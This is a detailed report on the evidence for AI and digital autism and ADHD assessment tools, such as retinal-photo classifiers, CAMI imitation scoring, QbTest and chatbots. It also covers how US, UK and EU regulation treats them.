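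Clinics could limit the increase by using the app only after a positive questionnaire, in place of the interview that busy doctors skip. This would reduce false alarms, but the app could no longer find autistic children whom the questionnaire misses. The 2023 study offers almost no evidence on how many false alarms this would remove, because only two neurotypical children in it had screened positive on the questionnaire, both of whom the app classified correctly.

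Perochon and colleagues suggest that children with high-confidence positive results could be assessed first or start therapy while they wait. Putting some children first does not shorten the average wait, and nobody has yet tested whether the confidence score identifies those who would gain most. Starting help early depends less on the score, because a toddler with a language delay can start speech therapy whether or not a specialist later diagnoses autism. Kurmashev and Karaieva want health services to judge screening by what follows it, including how long children wait for an assessment and whether support begins before diagnosis.

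## Autism tests announced or sold without medical-device authorisation

SenseToKnow's developers are gathering evidence for the FDA. Families hear about other autism tests much earlier, when a university announces a research result or a news site writes about a promising invention. They can also fill in an online questionnaire or ask a chatbot without involving a clinician. American law does not stop anyone from calling a research result a test. It regulates the distribution of products meant for diagnosis, and whether a product is meant for diagnosis depends largely on what its maker claims.

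### Perfect scores from photographs of the eye

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, develops from the same tissue as the brain, so researchers have looked there for signs of autism. Jae Han Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, trained software on retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Half of the 958 children and adolescents were autistic and half were typically developing. The software correctly classified every participant in its test sets.

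Kim and colleagues called retinal photographs a "viable candidate" for autism screening. In a May 2024 company blog post, *100% accurate diagnosis of Autism simply by AI reading*, Fulks presented the method as a way to diagnose autism and said the result was "really" true. Nobody had tested the method at a second hospital.

By then, Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024) had pointed out a likely flaw in how the researchers collected the photographs. According to the paper, autistic children sat with a caregiver in a welcoming room set aside for them, while the comparison photographs came from an ordinary eye examination room. The researchers photographed the autistic group over a few months in 2022, but took the comparison photographs from hospital records going back to 2007. The software could have used any difference in camera, settings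 or lighting to distinguish the groups.

The software still scored perfectly when given only the tenth of the image containing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the disc matters in autism. But a change in brightness or sharpness affects the disc as much as the rest of the photograph, so the result doesn't rule out that simpler explanation.

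The software was also much worse at distinguishing levels of severity. Its AUC was 0.74 for separating children with high ADOS-2 severity scores from those with lower ones, and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, for severity as rated by caregivers. All the children in these comparisons were autistic, so the difference between the two rooms could no longer help. Severity may be harder to see in the eye, but these results are what one would expect if the software had learned to recognise the photography.

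Thinking Person's Guide to Autism adds that the software should have found at least one undiagnosed autistic child in the comparison group. This argument is reasonable for South Korea, where a 2011 population survey estimated that nearly 2% of children in mainstream schools were autistic, most of them undiagnosed. At that rate, a group of 479 children would include about nine autistic children. The argument is weaker if the researchers had already screened out children with possible signs of autism.

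Even without the flaw, the study would not have tested what a clinic needs, because Kim and colleagues excluded children with other medical or psychiatric conditions. They acknowledge that the main challenge is to tell autism from other developmental disorders. Photographing both groups in the same room, with the same camera and over the same months, would fix the flaw. Researchers would also need a second hospital's patients, including children with language delay or ADHD, to test that distinction.

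No independent replication seems to have followed. The nearest evidence comes from *Retinal Structures in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Montazeri, Liu and Emami-Naeini, 2025), which measured retinal thickness in 49 autistic adults and 86 others using scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The inner retina was on average 5.7 micrometres thicker in the autistic group. Some earlier studies also found thickening, but others found thinning, and Kim and colleagues cite the thinning findings in support of their result.

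The groups' measurements also overlapped substantially. If the measurements are normally distributed, a randomly chosen autistic adult would have a thicker inner retina than a randomly chosen non-autistic one only about 61% of the time. This makes the perfect score in the Korean study harder to believe but does not refute it, because photographs of children may contain other information.

### From a school project to an "AI test"

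The idea of detecting autism from retinal images became more widely known in 2026 through Edward Kang, a 17-year-old from New Jersey who taught himself machine learning. His project, RetinaMind, won second place and $175,000 in a national science competition. He began by trying to improve on a Hong Kong study, apparently *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (2020). Its autistic participants came from schools for pupils with autism and intellectual disabilities, so software trained on their images could partly be detecting intellectual disability.

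Kang added ADHD because he thought a diagnostic tool should distinguish between conditions, which improved on the Korean study's question. RetinaMind runs several models on the same photograph and averages their predictions to give a percentage each for autism, ADHD and neither. "The diagnosis with the highest confidence becomes the official diagnosis of the model," he said in Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an A.I. Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*.

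Descriptions of the project varied by source. The competition organiser's page, Society for Science's *Edward Kang*, describes models "to screen" for neurodevelopmental disorders. The poster by Kang (2026) reports "89% accuracy in Autism and ADHD Diagnosis". By July, The Star was calling the project a test, in an article headlined *A teenager just turned eye scans into an AI test for autism*.

Neither article reports how many people the 89% figure is based on or how often the model was right about each condition. If it were right for 89% of autistic children and 89% of non-autistic children, only about one in five positive results would be correct in routine screening, where one child in 31 is autistic.

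Both articles also repeat Kang's remark that earlier studies had separated autistic from neurotypical people with close to 100% accuracy, so the new claim starts from a disputed result. They include a caution from Paul Lipkin, a paediatrician at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, that any differences in the retina might reflect neurological conditions in general. Kang agreed and called the work a proof of concept, but the headlines left out both points. In Rutgers Health's *Internship Helps High School Senior Rethink What Autism Diagnostics Should Do*, he said that future tools should identify subtypes that could guide treatment.

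### Scoring how well a child copies movements

The Computerized Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI) has a better foundation. Many autistic children have difficulty copying other people's movements, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Kennedy Krieger have spent several years trying to measure this automatically. The latest version uses ordinary video.

A child watches an actor perform a series of unfamiliar, dance-like movements on a large screen and copies them at the same time. Kinfu, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized Assessment of Motor Imitation for Distinguishing Autism in Video (CAMI-2DNet)*, describe how the software scores the attempt:

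1. It locates the joints, such as elbows and knees, in every frame.
2. A neural network separates the movement itself from the child's body shape and the camera angle. It learned to do this partly from animated characters of different builds making identical movements.
3. The software lines up the child's movements with the actor's in time and calculates how similar they are for each part of the body.
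4. A weighted average gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for closer imitation.

The study included 185 children aged six to 12, 82 of them autistic and 103 neurotypical. For 47 of the children, the team also had imitation scores from trained observers and results from an older version of CAMI that needs a depth-sensing camera.

| Scoring method | Children | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained observers | 47 | 0.79 |
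| Older CAMI with depth camera | 47 | 0.86 |
| CAMI from ordinary video | 47 | 0.84 |
| CAMI from ordinary video, first attempt at each sequence | 182 | 0.79 and 0.77 |
| CAMI from ordinary video, second attempt at each sequence | 54 and 61 | 0.85 and 0.86 |

The first attempts by 182 children are the best guide, because far fewer children made a second attempt and more than half of those who did may have come from the smaller group. The AUCs for the first attempts are useful for one short task and comparable to the human observers' result, but well below what a diagnosis would require.

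The comparison was also easy. It included no group of non-autistic children with ADHD or another developmental condition, although the depth-camera version had distinguished autistic children from those with ADHD in an earlier study. Every child had to score at least 80 on an intelligence test or one of its main parts. Kinfu and colleagues write that imitation is only one aspect of autism and that the tool "complements, but does not necessarily replace" assessments of social communication and repetitive behaviour.

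The publicity in August 2026 went further. *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026), an article from the university, calls CAMI a "new and effective way to assess for autism". *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (6abc, 2026), a local television report, says the researchers aim to give clinics, schools and families "a faster diagnostic tool", not to replace physicians.

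These two aims conflict because a physician can combine an imitation score with a history and an examination, while a school or a parent has only the score. René Vidal, who helped lead the research, told the station that CAMI could become "an automated component of the complete diagnosis", which fits the paper. But Kinfu's statement that the team uses the score "to see if that child is in the spectrum or not" does not fit it.

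6abc also reports that the researchers "screened" 183 children and achieved 80% to 85% accuracy. The children had known diagnoses before the software scored them, so this was not screening. The paper's main results are AUCs, and an AUC of 0.85 does not mean 85% of results are correct. Among children in general, even 85% sensitivity and specificity would mean about five false alarms for every correct positive. The ratio would be worse in a school, because many autistic children aged 6 to 12 already have a diagnosis.

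### Online questionnaires and chatbots

Adults who wonder whether they are autistic often start with a free online questionnaire, such as the 10-question AQ-10 or the 80-question RAADS-R. Researchers developed both by comparing autistic people with people who had little reason to suspect autism, and the questionnaires perform much worse among people who do suspect it.

*Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder in adults* (Ashwood et al., 2016) evaluated the AQ-10 in 476 adults referred to a specialist clinic. The questionnaire flagged 77% of the autistic adults (its sensitivity), but also 71% of the non-autistic ones (a specificity of 29%), and 64% of those who scored below the cutoff were autistic. *The Effectiveness of RAADS-R as a Screening Tool for Adult ASD Populations* (Jones et al., 2021) found that the RAADS-R, a longer questionnaire, flagged all 17 autistic adults at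 a British service, but also 32 of the 33 who were not autistic. A referred adult therefore learns very little from either score, though neither study shows how the questionnaires perform among people who take them out of curiosity.

Online screeners can also lead directly into paid care. In February 2026, Catalight, a non-profit group with more than 15,000 practitioners, announced an online screener that "Offers Path to Autism Diagnosis and Care". Two months later, Catalight's *Collaboration Connects Early Autism Diagnosis with High-Quality, Outcomes-Driven Care* (2026) announced a partnership in which doctors can use Canvas Dx to diagnose children, then refer them to Catalight for treatment. Catalight promises to start care within ten business days of the assessment. Families could avoid a long wait, but an organisation that offers both screening and treatment has an interest in the screening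 results.

Besides adding up answers, a chatbot can ask when a child's difficulties began, whether anyone has tested her hearing and what else might explain her behaviour. Many people already use chatbots this way for health in general. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, but it gave no separate figure for autism.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) is the best experiment on what people gain from asking chatbots for medical advice, though it did not cover autism. It gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than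 a control group using their usual methods. Users often left out important details, and they did not always act on good suggestions.

Those models date from 2024, and current ones are much better, so the figures do not describe today's chatbots. But the problem of incomplete accounts applies strongly to autism, because a parent who already suspects it will tend to describe the signs that fit, and the chatbot never sees the child. To measure how much this matters, researchers would need to let worried parents talk freely to a current model, then have experts assess every child.

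AI providers' terms put the responsibility on users and businesses. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and since October 2025 its usage policies have barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It says ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions launched in January 2026, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If a business uses Anthropic's models to give consumers medical guidance, Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review that guidance. These terms do not prevent a parent from asking a chatbot whether her son is autistic, or the chatbot from answering.

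### Where US law draws the line

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating a disease or other condition. The FDA infers that intention from the maker's labels, advertisements and public statements, and from how the product is designed and sold. A disclaimer counts as evidence but is not decisive if everything else about the product indicates that it is meant for diagnosis.

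Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions in 2016. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a pattern or signal from a device that records one.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or parent.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

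Software that reads retinal photographs fails the first condition even if only specialists use it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance of January 2026 relaxed enforcement of device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change may help little in autism, where a clinician nearly always has several explanations to consider.

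A companion guidance from the same month, *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by tracking sleep or exercise. It is now more permissive about wearable sensors but still excludes products that claim to diagnose a condition. The 2016 and 2019 versions cited the claim that a computer game will diagnose or treat autism as an example of what is not a wellness claim.

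The same imitation software or questionnaire can therefore change regulatory status even if its code stays the same. The FDA would probably treat different claims as follows.

| What the maker claims | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A game helps children practise copying dance moves | Wellness product, or not a medical product at all |
| A checklist of signs shows parents some possible conditions and when to see a doctor | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not normally enforce the rules |
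| Software shows a clinician how a family's answers match each DSM-5 criterion | Exempt decision support, if she can check the reasoning |
| Software tells a clinician from a video whether a child's imitation suggests autism | Device |
| An app tells parents whether their child is autistic | Device |

General chatbots are hard to classify under this scheme. A company that sells a general-purpose model and disclaims diagnosis has a good argument that it is not selling an autism test, but that argument is much weaker for a start-up that offers the same model on a page headed "Find out if your child is autistic".

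Publishing or publicising research projects such as CAMI and RetinaMind is not the same as selling a device. But if the Pennsylvania team began supplying CAMI to schools, the phrase "a faster diagnostic tool" would be evidence that CAMI was a medical device. Without authorisation, no regulator would have checked the maker's evidence, including whether parents and teachers understood the results, though this would not show that CAMI was inaccurate.

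### Enforcement

American regulators' best-known actions over autism products concern treatments, and no comparable public case against the seller of an autism test has drawn attention. In 2010, the FDA warned companies selling unapproved chelation products, which remove metals from the body, as treatments for autism and other conditions. In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against the brain-training company LearningRx over unproven claims to improve conditions including autism and ADHD. The company and its founder agreed to pay $200,000.

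A wellness label does not always protect a company from FDA action. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which marketed its wristband's blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. The agency said that measuring blood pressure is closely tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Its 2026 guidance allowed some blood pressure estimates as wellness features under certain conditions. An autism score has no obvious everyday wellness use, so its seller would find it harder to justify a wellness label.

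The FTC can act even when a product is not a medical device, because it requires advertisers to have sound scientific evidence for health claims. An advertiser who promised "100% accurate" diagnosis from an eye photograph would have to defend the Korean study's method. This requirement does not apply to a news report that repeats the figure without selling anything.

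## QbTest and the British approach to computer tests for ADHD

The FDA's special controls for autism diagnosis aids do not require a maker to show that clinicians make better decisions with the device. British researchers looked for such evidence on QbTest, a computer test for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Clinicians diagnose ADHD, like autism, from behaviour and history, and British families wait a long time for a diagnosis. The main trial of QbTest compared clinicians' decisions with and without its result, whereas the main trials of Canvas Dx and EarliPoint compared the device's result alone with experts' diagnoses.

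### What QbTest measures

During the QbTest, a child sits at a computer for 15 to 20 minutes with a small reflector on the forehead. Younger children press a button whenever a circle appears, unless a cross appears in front of it. Older children watch a stream of coloured shapes and press when two in a row match in both colour and shape, which also tests working memory. An infrared camera follows the reflector to measure how much the child moves. The report compares the child's scores for attention, impulsivity and activity with those of other people of the same age and sex.

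QbTest is not very accurate on its own. Earlier studies put its AUC between 0.70 and 0.80. *The Quantified Behavioral Test*, a study of adult patients, found an AUC of 0.65 for the activity score and about 0.55, barely better than guessing, for the other two scores. At the maker's recommended cutoff, the activity score had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 48%.

The psychiatrist Samuele Cortese argues in National Elf Service's *QbTest is not a diagnostic tool* that the test cannot diagnose ADHD, partly because some people with ADHD perform normally on every test of this kind. A diagnosis also depends on how long the difficulties have lasted and how much they disrupt the child's life, which a single session at a screen cannot measure. The result might still help a clinician who has no report from the child's school, or who has conflicting accounts from parents and teachers.

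### The AQUA trial

Hollis, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of a computerised test of attention and activity (QbTest)*, report AQUA, a randomised trial at ten child mental health and community paediatric clinics in England. Five of the clinics already used QbTest. The trial enrolled children aged 6 to 17 who were having their first ADHD assessment. It excluded those who were not fluent in English or who might have a moderate or severe intellectual disability.

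The researchers randomly assigned 267 children to two groups. Seventeen never came for an assessment, which left 250 in the analysis. All 250 had the clinic's usual assessment and took QbTest, nearly always by the second appointment. In one group (123 children), the clinician received the QbTest report immediately. In the other (127), the researchers withheld it until the trial ended. Clinicians at each site saw children from both groups.

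The main outcome was the number of appointments clinicians needed to diagnose ADHD or rule it out within six months. At any appointment, clinicians with the report were 44% more likely to reach a decision (95% confidence interval 4% to 101%).

| Outcome at six months | Report provided | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reached a decision | 94 of 123 (76%) | 76 of 127 (60%) |
| Diagnosed ADHD | 69 (56%) | 65 (51%) |
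| Ruled out ADHD | 25 (20%) | 11 (9%) |
| Clinician "definitely" sure | 61% | 48% |
| Median consultation time to a decision | 150 minutes | 165 minutes |
| Median wait for a decision | 96 days | 108 days |

The paper's abstract gives 50% instead of 60% for decisions without the report, which makes the benefit look larger than it was. The true difference is about one extra decision for every six children tested. Most of the extra decisions ruled ADHD out. The difference appeared at the third appointment, when nearly all the clinicians in the first group would have had the report.

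Consultation time fell by 15% after statistical adjustment, but the wait in days did not fall significantly, because clinics varied so much in how they scheduled appointments. Cortese's commentary overstates the saving when it credits QbTest with "reducing the diagnostic delay by 15%", since that figure applies to consultation time. The trial also could not account for the time QbTest itself takes, because both groups took the test. A 15-minute saving for the clinician is no greater than the length of the test, although a healthcare assistant can supervise it instead.

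The cost comparison is also incomplete. Clinic appointments cost about £2.40 less per child when clinicians had the report, but this excludes the price of the test, which was then £20 to £22. Hollis and colleagues sensibly call the result cost neutral rather than a saving.

### Why "no difference in accuracy" is weaker than it sounds

To check the clinics' decisions, two experienced child psychiatrists made their own diagnoses from a standard package of questionnaires and interviews, without knowing which group each child was in. Sensitivity was 86.0% and specificity 39.5% when clinicians had the QbTest report, compared with 96.1% and 36.0% when they did not. Hollis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy and concluded that QbTest speeds up decisions without making them less accurate.

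The percentages and confidence intervals imply the following counts.

| Research psychiatrists' diagnosis | Clinic's decision | Report provided | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | ADHD | 37 | 49 |
| ADHD | Not ADHD | 6 | 2 |
| Not ADHD | ADHD | 26 | 16 |
| Not ADHD | Not ADHD | 17 | 9 |

Clinicians ruled out ADHD in 12 more of these children with the report than without it. The psychiatrists agreed with eight of the additional decisions and disagreed with four. They agreed with 59% of the ADHD diagnoses that clinicians made with the report, compared with 75% of those made without it. Hollis and colleagues argue that the report led to more ADHD diagnoses because clinicians worked faster, not because they made more false positives. These results do not support that explanation, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

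The psychiatrists' diagnoses were a weak standard. They did not see the clinics' records, and for 123 of the 241 children they assessed, they lacked information from either the parent or the teacher. ADHD has to be present in more than one setting, so a missing account makes it harder to diagnose. These gaps probably made the clinics appear to overdiagnose ADHD in both groups. The published totals are also hard to reconcile. The psychiatrists reportedly diagnosed ADHD in 171 children, but only 94 of them appear in the accuracy figures, so 77 of the 79 children left out of those figures would have to have been diagnosed with it. The accuracy figures may use a narrower definition of ADHD.

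The trial therefore gives good evidence that the report led to more decisions, but it does not show whether those decisions were as accurate as the ones clinicians would have made without the report.

### What withholding the report reveals

An accuracy study ends with the device's result, so it cannot show whether a clinician would have reached the same conclusion anyway, ignored the result or been misled by it. In AQUA, all of these reactions affected the outcome. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random and every child took the test, the report itself is the best explanation for the difference in decisions.

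Such a trial can give a very different result from an accuracy study. QbTest alone is poor at identifying who has ADHD, yet it changed what clinicians did. An autism device could agree with experts 95% of the time and still not change what clinicians do, if it agreed only about children whose diagnosis was already obvious.

However, AQUA did not compare the QbTest report with any other kind of report, so it cannot show whether the test results themselves led to the faster decisions. An official-looking document might encourage a hesitant clinician to close a case whatever it contained. Clinicians' confidence rose in the trial but their accuracy did not measurably improve, which is consistent with either explanation. A third group, whose clinicians received a plain written description of how the child behaved during the session, would have helped to separate the two.

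The clinicians in the other group already had some of this information because they sat in the room during the test. Hollis and colleagues note that this probably reduced the measured benefit. The results may also depend on slow British services. In a European survey, the average time from a first doctor's visit to an ADHD diagnosis was 18.3 months in the United Kingdom and 3.0 months in Italy, so a test that speeds up decisions would help Italian families less.

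Evidence from routine care supports the same conclusion but is weaker. NICE's *Digital technologies for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (2024) cites five before-and-after studies, which found that clinicians needed fewer consultations to reach a decision once their clinics adopted QbTest. The pandemic badly disrupted the largest study of the test's introduction into clinics, and NICE's reviewers judged it to be at serious risk of bias.

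### What NICE recommends and what it leaves to research

NICE recommends QbTest as an option to help diagnose ADHD in people aged 6 to 17, but only alongside a standard assessment by a healthcare professional. It relied heavily on the AQUA trial in its guidance. In October 2024, NICE assessed several other uses and products and restricted all of them to research.

| Use | NICE's position | Main reason |
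|---|---|---|
| QbTest, ages 6 to 17, with a standard assessment | Recommended as an option | AQUA measured its effect on decisions |
| QbTest in adults | Research only | No study combined it with a clinical assessment |
| QbCheck, a webcam version for use at home | Research only | No study used it alongside an assessment |
| Virtual reality tests from two other companies | Research only | Little or no evidence on decisions |
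| Any of the tests to track response to treatment | Research only | For QbTest, two studies, both at high risk of bias |

QbCheck comes from the same company as QbTest and produces the same scores, but it senses movement differently and a child can take it with no professional present. NICE decided that the AQUA results did not apply to it. The FDA was more lenient with EarliPoint, lifting its restriction to specialist centres without a trial outside those centres. However, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, while NICE advises the health service on whether it is worth using. QbTest is on sale in Britain for people aged 6 to 60, a much wider range than NICE recommends.

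NICE also rejected using any of the tests alone. Its clinical experts worried that services would use them to decide who gets a full assessment, or even to diagnose people at that early stage. The committee said this would be inappropriate and contrary to the tests' stated purpose. Services would also find it tempting, because it would shorten the waiting list far more than saving a few minutes in a clinic would.

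Some services have already replaced part of the usual assessment with QbTest. The systematic review *QbTest for ADHD assessment and medication management* describes a clinic that used the test instead of some school observations. Staff reported fewer appointments and quicker educational support. But AQUA tested QbTest as an addition to the usual assessment, so its results cannot justify removing part of that assessment. A school observation shows how a child copes with other children, noise and boredom, none of which the test reproduces.

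The committee accepted several criticisms of AQUA. Many children had no decision after six months, and the time-to-decision analysis depended on the assumption that they would later get decisions at the same rate as the others. An independent assessment group therefore judged those results to be at high risk of bias. The comparison of 76% with 60% does not depend on this assumption. NICE called the effect on accuracy uncertain and noted that the trial may have been too small to detect a loss of sensitivity, so the assessment group also modelled the effect of QbTest making diagnoses less accurate.

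In the main analysis, QbTest cost £6,184 for each additional year of life in full health, far below the £20,000 that Hollis and colleagues used as a threshold. The test remained good value in nearly all the other scenarios. That conclusion is only as reliable as the AQUA trial, which supplied most of the data. Hollis and Cortese both sat on the NICE committee as specialist members. NICE excludes members it judges to have a conflict of interest, and its recommendation is narrow, but the recommendation would have looked more independent if Hollis, the trial's lead author, had not been on the committee.

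NICE has since moved the guidance to a different series, as HealthTech guidance 729, and states that the recommendations have not changed. It last reviewed them in October 2024. NHS England's *Report of the independent ADHD Taskforce* calls for NICE to prioritise rapid assessments of digital products.

### What a British autism assessment has to include

NICE's guidelines on autism, which it first published in 2011 for children and 2012 for adults, leave even less room for a single test. For children and teenagers, the core of the assessment team should be a paediatrician or child psychiatrist, a speech and language therapist, and a clinical or educational psychologist. The assessment should include:

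- the concerns of the parents and, where relevant, the child
- the child's experience of home, school and social care
- a developmental history and a medical history
- direct observation of the child's social and communication skills and behaviour
- a physical examination
- a search for other explanations and for conditions that accompany autism

Under the guideline, clinicians may use an autism-specific instrument for the history and the observation, but they should not diagnose autism from such an instrument alone. For adults, NICE also recommends that trained professionals work as a team and, where possible, involve someone who knew the person as a child or consult old school reports. NHS England's 2023 framework for autism assessment services builds on these guidelines.

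A score from software would be one more piece of evidence in this process. Specialists would still need to take a history, carry out an examination and look for other conditions, which takes up most of their time. An autism tool could help clinicians reach a decision when accounts conflict, as QbTest did in AQUA, but that would save time only at the end of the process.

Assessments often fall short of the guidelines even when no software is involved. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Improving ADHD and autism services* (2026) describes a young woman who was assessed online in about 50 minutes by an independent provider paid by the NHS. The provider did not use a recognised structured instrument, explore whether she masked her difficulties or properly consider what her parents said. The Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, found that this was not the comprehensive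 assessment NICE calls for. A quick, authoritative-looking score from a software tool could make such an assessment appear more thorough than it was.

Clinics in England that only diagnose autism or ADHD do not have to register with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, so their work may go unchecked. The Ombudsman wants the government to close this gap. No national data exist on how many assessments take place remotely, but many independent providers do most of theirs that way.

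The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman also reports that evidence on digital and AI tools has not kept up with the market. It recommends that the health department and NHS England set up a process to gather better evidence, and that NICE then assess these tools and update its guidance on autism and ADHD. The 2024 guidance on digital tests covers only ADHD, so an NHS service considering AI software for autism assessments cannot use it to judge whether the software helps.

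### How device law fixes a tool's role

Before a company sells a medical device in Britain or the EU, it has to define the device's intended purpose, roughly the equivalent of the American indications for use. The maker's label, instructions and promotional material legally define this purpose, which determines which safety rules apply and what the evidence has to cover. A company that describes its software as helping a specialist diagnose autism in toddlers cannot then advertise it to schools as a test for teenagers. EU law expressly forbids makers from suggesting other uses.

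Device law mainly binds the maker. A clinic that uses QbTest to turn children away before an assessment is going against the test's instructions and NICE's advice, but the maker has not necessarily broken the law. Preventing this misuse is therefore largely up to those who pay for and inspect services, which makes the lack of inspection of diagnosis-only clinics more serious.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. Software that uses AI to inform an autism diagnosis would normally count as high-risk, because EU device rules require an outside body to review it before sale. The maker will have to design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it. The Act mentions the danger of automation bias. Clinics will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

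These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the amendment completed the legislative process in 2026.

| EU rules | Date for high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Medical device law | Already applies |
| AI Act, stand-alone systems such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027, previously August 2026 |
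| AI Act, systems covered by product safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously August 2027 |

Other parts of the AI Act already apply, and a duty to label AI-generated content took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. That duty hardly affects software that scores a child's behaviour.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that machinery was fully exempted from direct application of the Act but medical devices were not, so device makers will probably have to comply with both the Act and medical device law. Their duties could still shrink before 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements that overlap with existing product law. The Act does not cover sales in Great Britain, but a company that sells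 the same software in both markets may well build it to the EU standard.

Even if they applied in full, the oversight rules would require only that a clinician be able to overrule the software, and a maker could satisfy them with clear warnings and good training. AQUA measured what clinicians did once they had the result, which warnings and training records can't show.

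## What evidence each role would need

The AQUA trial tested only whether clinicians decide sooner when they have a QbTest report. A tool in a different role needs a different trial, because the right comparison, the outcome to measure and the harm from an error depend on the role. The table gives the minimum evidence that would justify each of the seven roles. No regulator has adopted these minimums. They are based on what the studies of Canvas Dx, EarliPoint and the other tools established or left unanswered.

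| Role | Claim | Population and comparator | Outcome that matters | Worst likely error | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clinicians | Trainees who use it diagnose more accurately | Clinicians in training; the usual course | Accuracy with their next real patients | A trainee learns a wrong rule and applies it for years | Randomised trial in which experts assess the trainees' patients, including those ruled out |
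| Screening | It finds autistic children earlier, at a tolerable cost in false alarms | All children of one age at routine visits; the current questionnaire | Age at diagnosis and first support; extra assessments | A wrong all-clear stops parents from seeking help | Both tests given to the same children, with follow-up of those who screen negative |
| Ordering a waiting list | Children whom delay would harm most go first | Referred children; date order or a clinician's triage | Time to support for those with the greatest needs; longest wait for anyone | A child with subtle signs drops down the list again and again | Trial of the new order, with a maximum wait |
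| Collecting data remotely | A distant clinician can judge as well as one in the room | Referred children at home; in-person assessment | Agreement between the two; share who still need a visit | The recording omits something and the clinician never knows | Separate clinicians assess each child both ways, with plenty of non-autistic children |
| Aiding a specialist | The specialist decides sooner, or better in doubtful cases | Children at specialist clinics; specialists without the result | Time to a decision that later proves right | A score hurries the specialist past another condition | Randomised trial with follow-up of doubtful cases |
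| Aiding a trained non-specialist | The clinician settles more cases correctly | Children with a concern in primary care; equally trained clinicians without the tool | Correct decisions as a share of all children | The clinician adopts a wrong result and nobody checks it | Randomised trial in which blinded experts assess every child |
| Deciding alone | In clear cases it is as reliable as a specialist team, and faster | Referred children; the usual pathway | Wrong diagnoses, missed conditions and the child's later progress | A wrong diagnosis stands for years | Large blinded accuracy study, then a randomised trial with long follow-up |

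### The roles that are hardest to test

Reordering a waiting list can do harm even though every child still sees a clinician, because it doesn't create any appointments. Suppose a clinic assesses five children a week and moves one child forward by 130 places. That child waits 26 weeks less, and each of the 130 children she passes waits a fifth of a week more, for a total of 26 weeks.

Using software to reorder the waiting list is an improvement only if the children who move up would have suffered more from waiting than those who move down. An autism score does not measure this, because children with obvious autism may score highest while a child with subtle signs who has stopped eating or attending nursery may score low. A trial would have to compare the software with a clinician reading the referral letters, and report what happened to the children at the back of the list.

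The difficulty in evaluating a screening test is finding the children it missed. Even expert assessment of every child on the day of screening would not find them all. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* describes a study by Brian and colleagues of 67 younger siblings of autistic children. Six were diagnosed with autism in middle childhood after experts had judged them not autistic at age three. At three, these six had milder signs and better language than the children diagnosed at that age. A screening trial that ends at 24 months would count such children as correct negatives.

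Makers have the most to gain from showing that a tool helps non-specialists, because primary care is the largest market and the place where a tool could relieve specialists most. For a fair comparison, if the clinicians with the tool have also taken a course, the clinicians without it must have taken the same course and be free to use the STAT. The Missouri study had no such comparison group. If a tool outperformed untrained doctors but not trained ones, that result would support training doctors.

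### Independent diagnoses for every child

The reference diagnosis has to come from experts who have not seen the tool's result. The main trials of Canvas Dx and EarliPoint met this condition. The Missouri study and the one at Children's National Hospital did not, so the high agreement they found between tool and experts is weak evidence. When experts are unsure about a child, researchers should follow that child for a year or two, as Geraldine Dawson proposed for EarliPoint, instead of dropping the case.

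Researchers should also count every child they enrol. Tools would be easier to compare if studies reported the share of all assessed children who got a definite and correct result. For Canvas Dx, this was 119 of 425 (28%). For EarliPoint, it was at least 546 of 1,064 (51%) in the latest published counts. That figure is a minimum because experts doubted the diagnosis of 252 children, and none of their results are counted as correct. Both shares are far below the sensitivities the companies report (98% for Canvas Dx and 80% for EarliPoint), but they are closer to what a family can expect when it agrees to the test.

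The conditions in which a tool is tested matter as much as its accuracy figures. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what makers should submit for AI devices. Under the draft, a maker's instructions on who prepares the input, and with what training, should match what it tested. The FDA also wants labels to describe the expertise of those who made the reference diagnosis, the success criteria set in advance, and how automated the device is meant to be. Labels should also give a confidence interval for every accuracy estimate.

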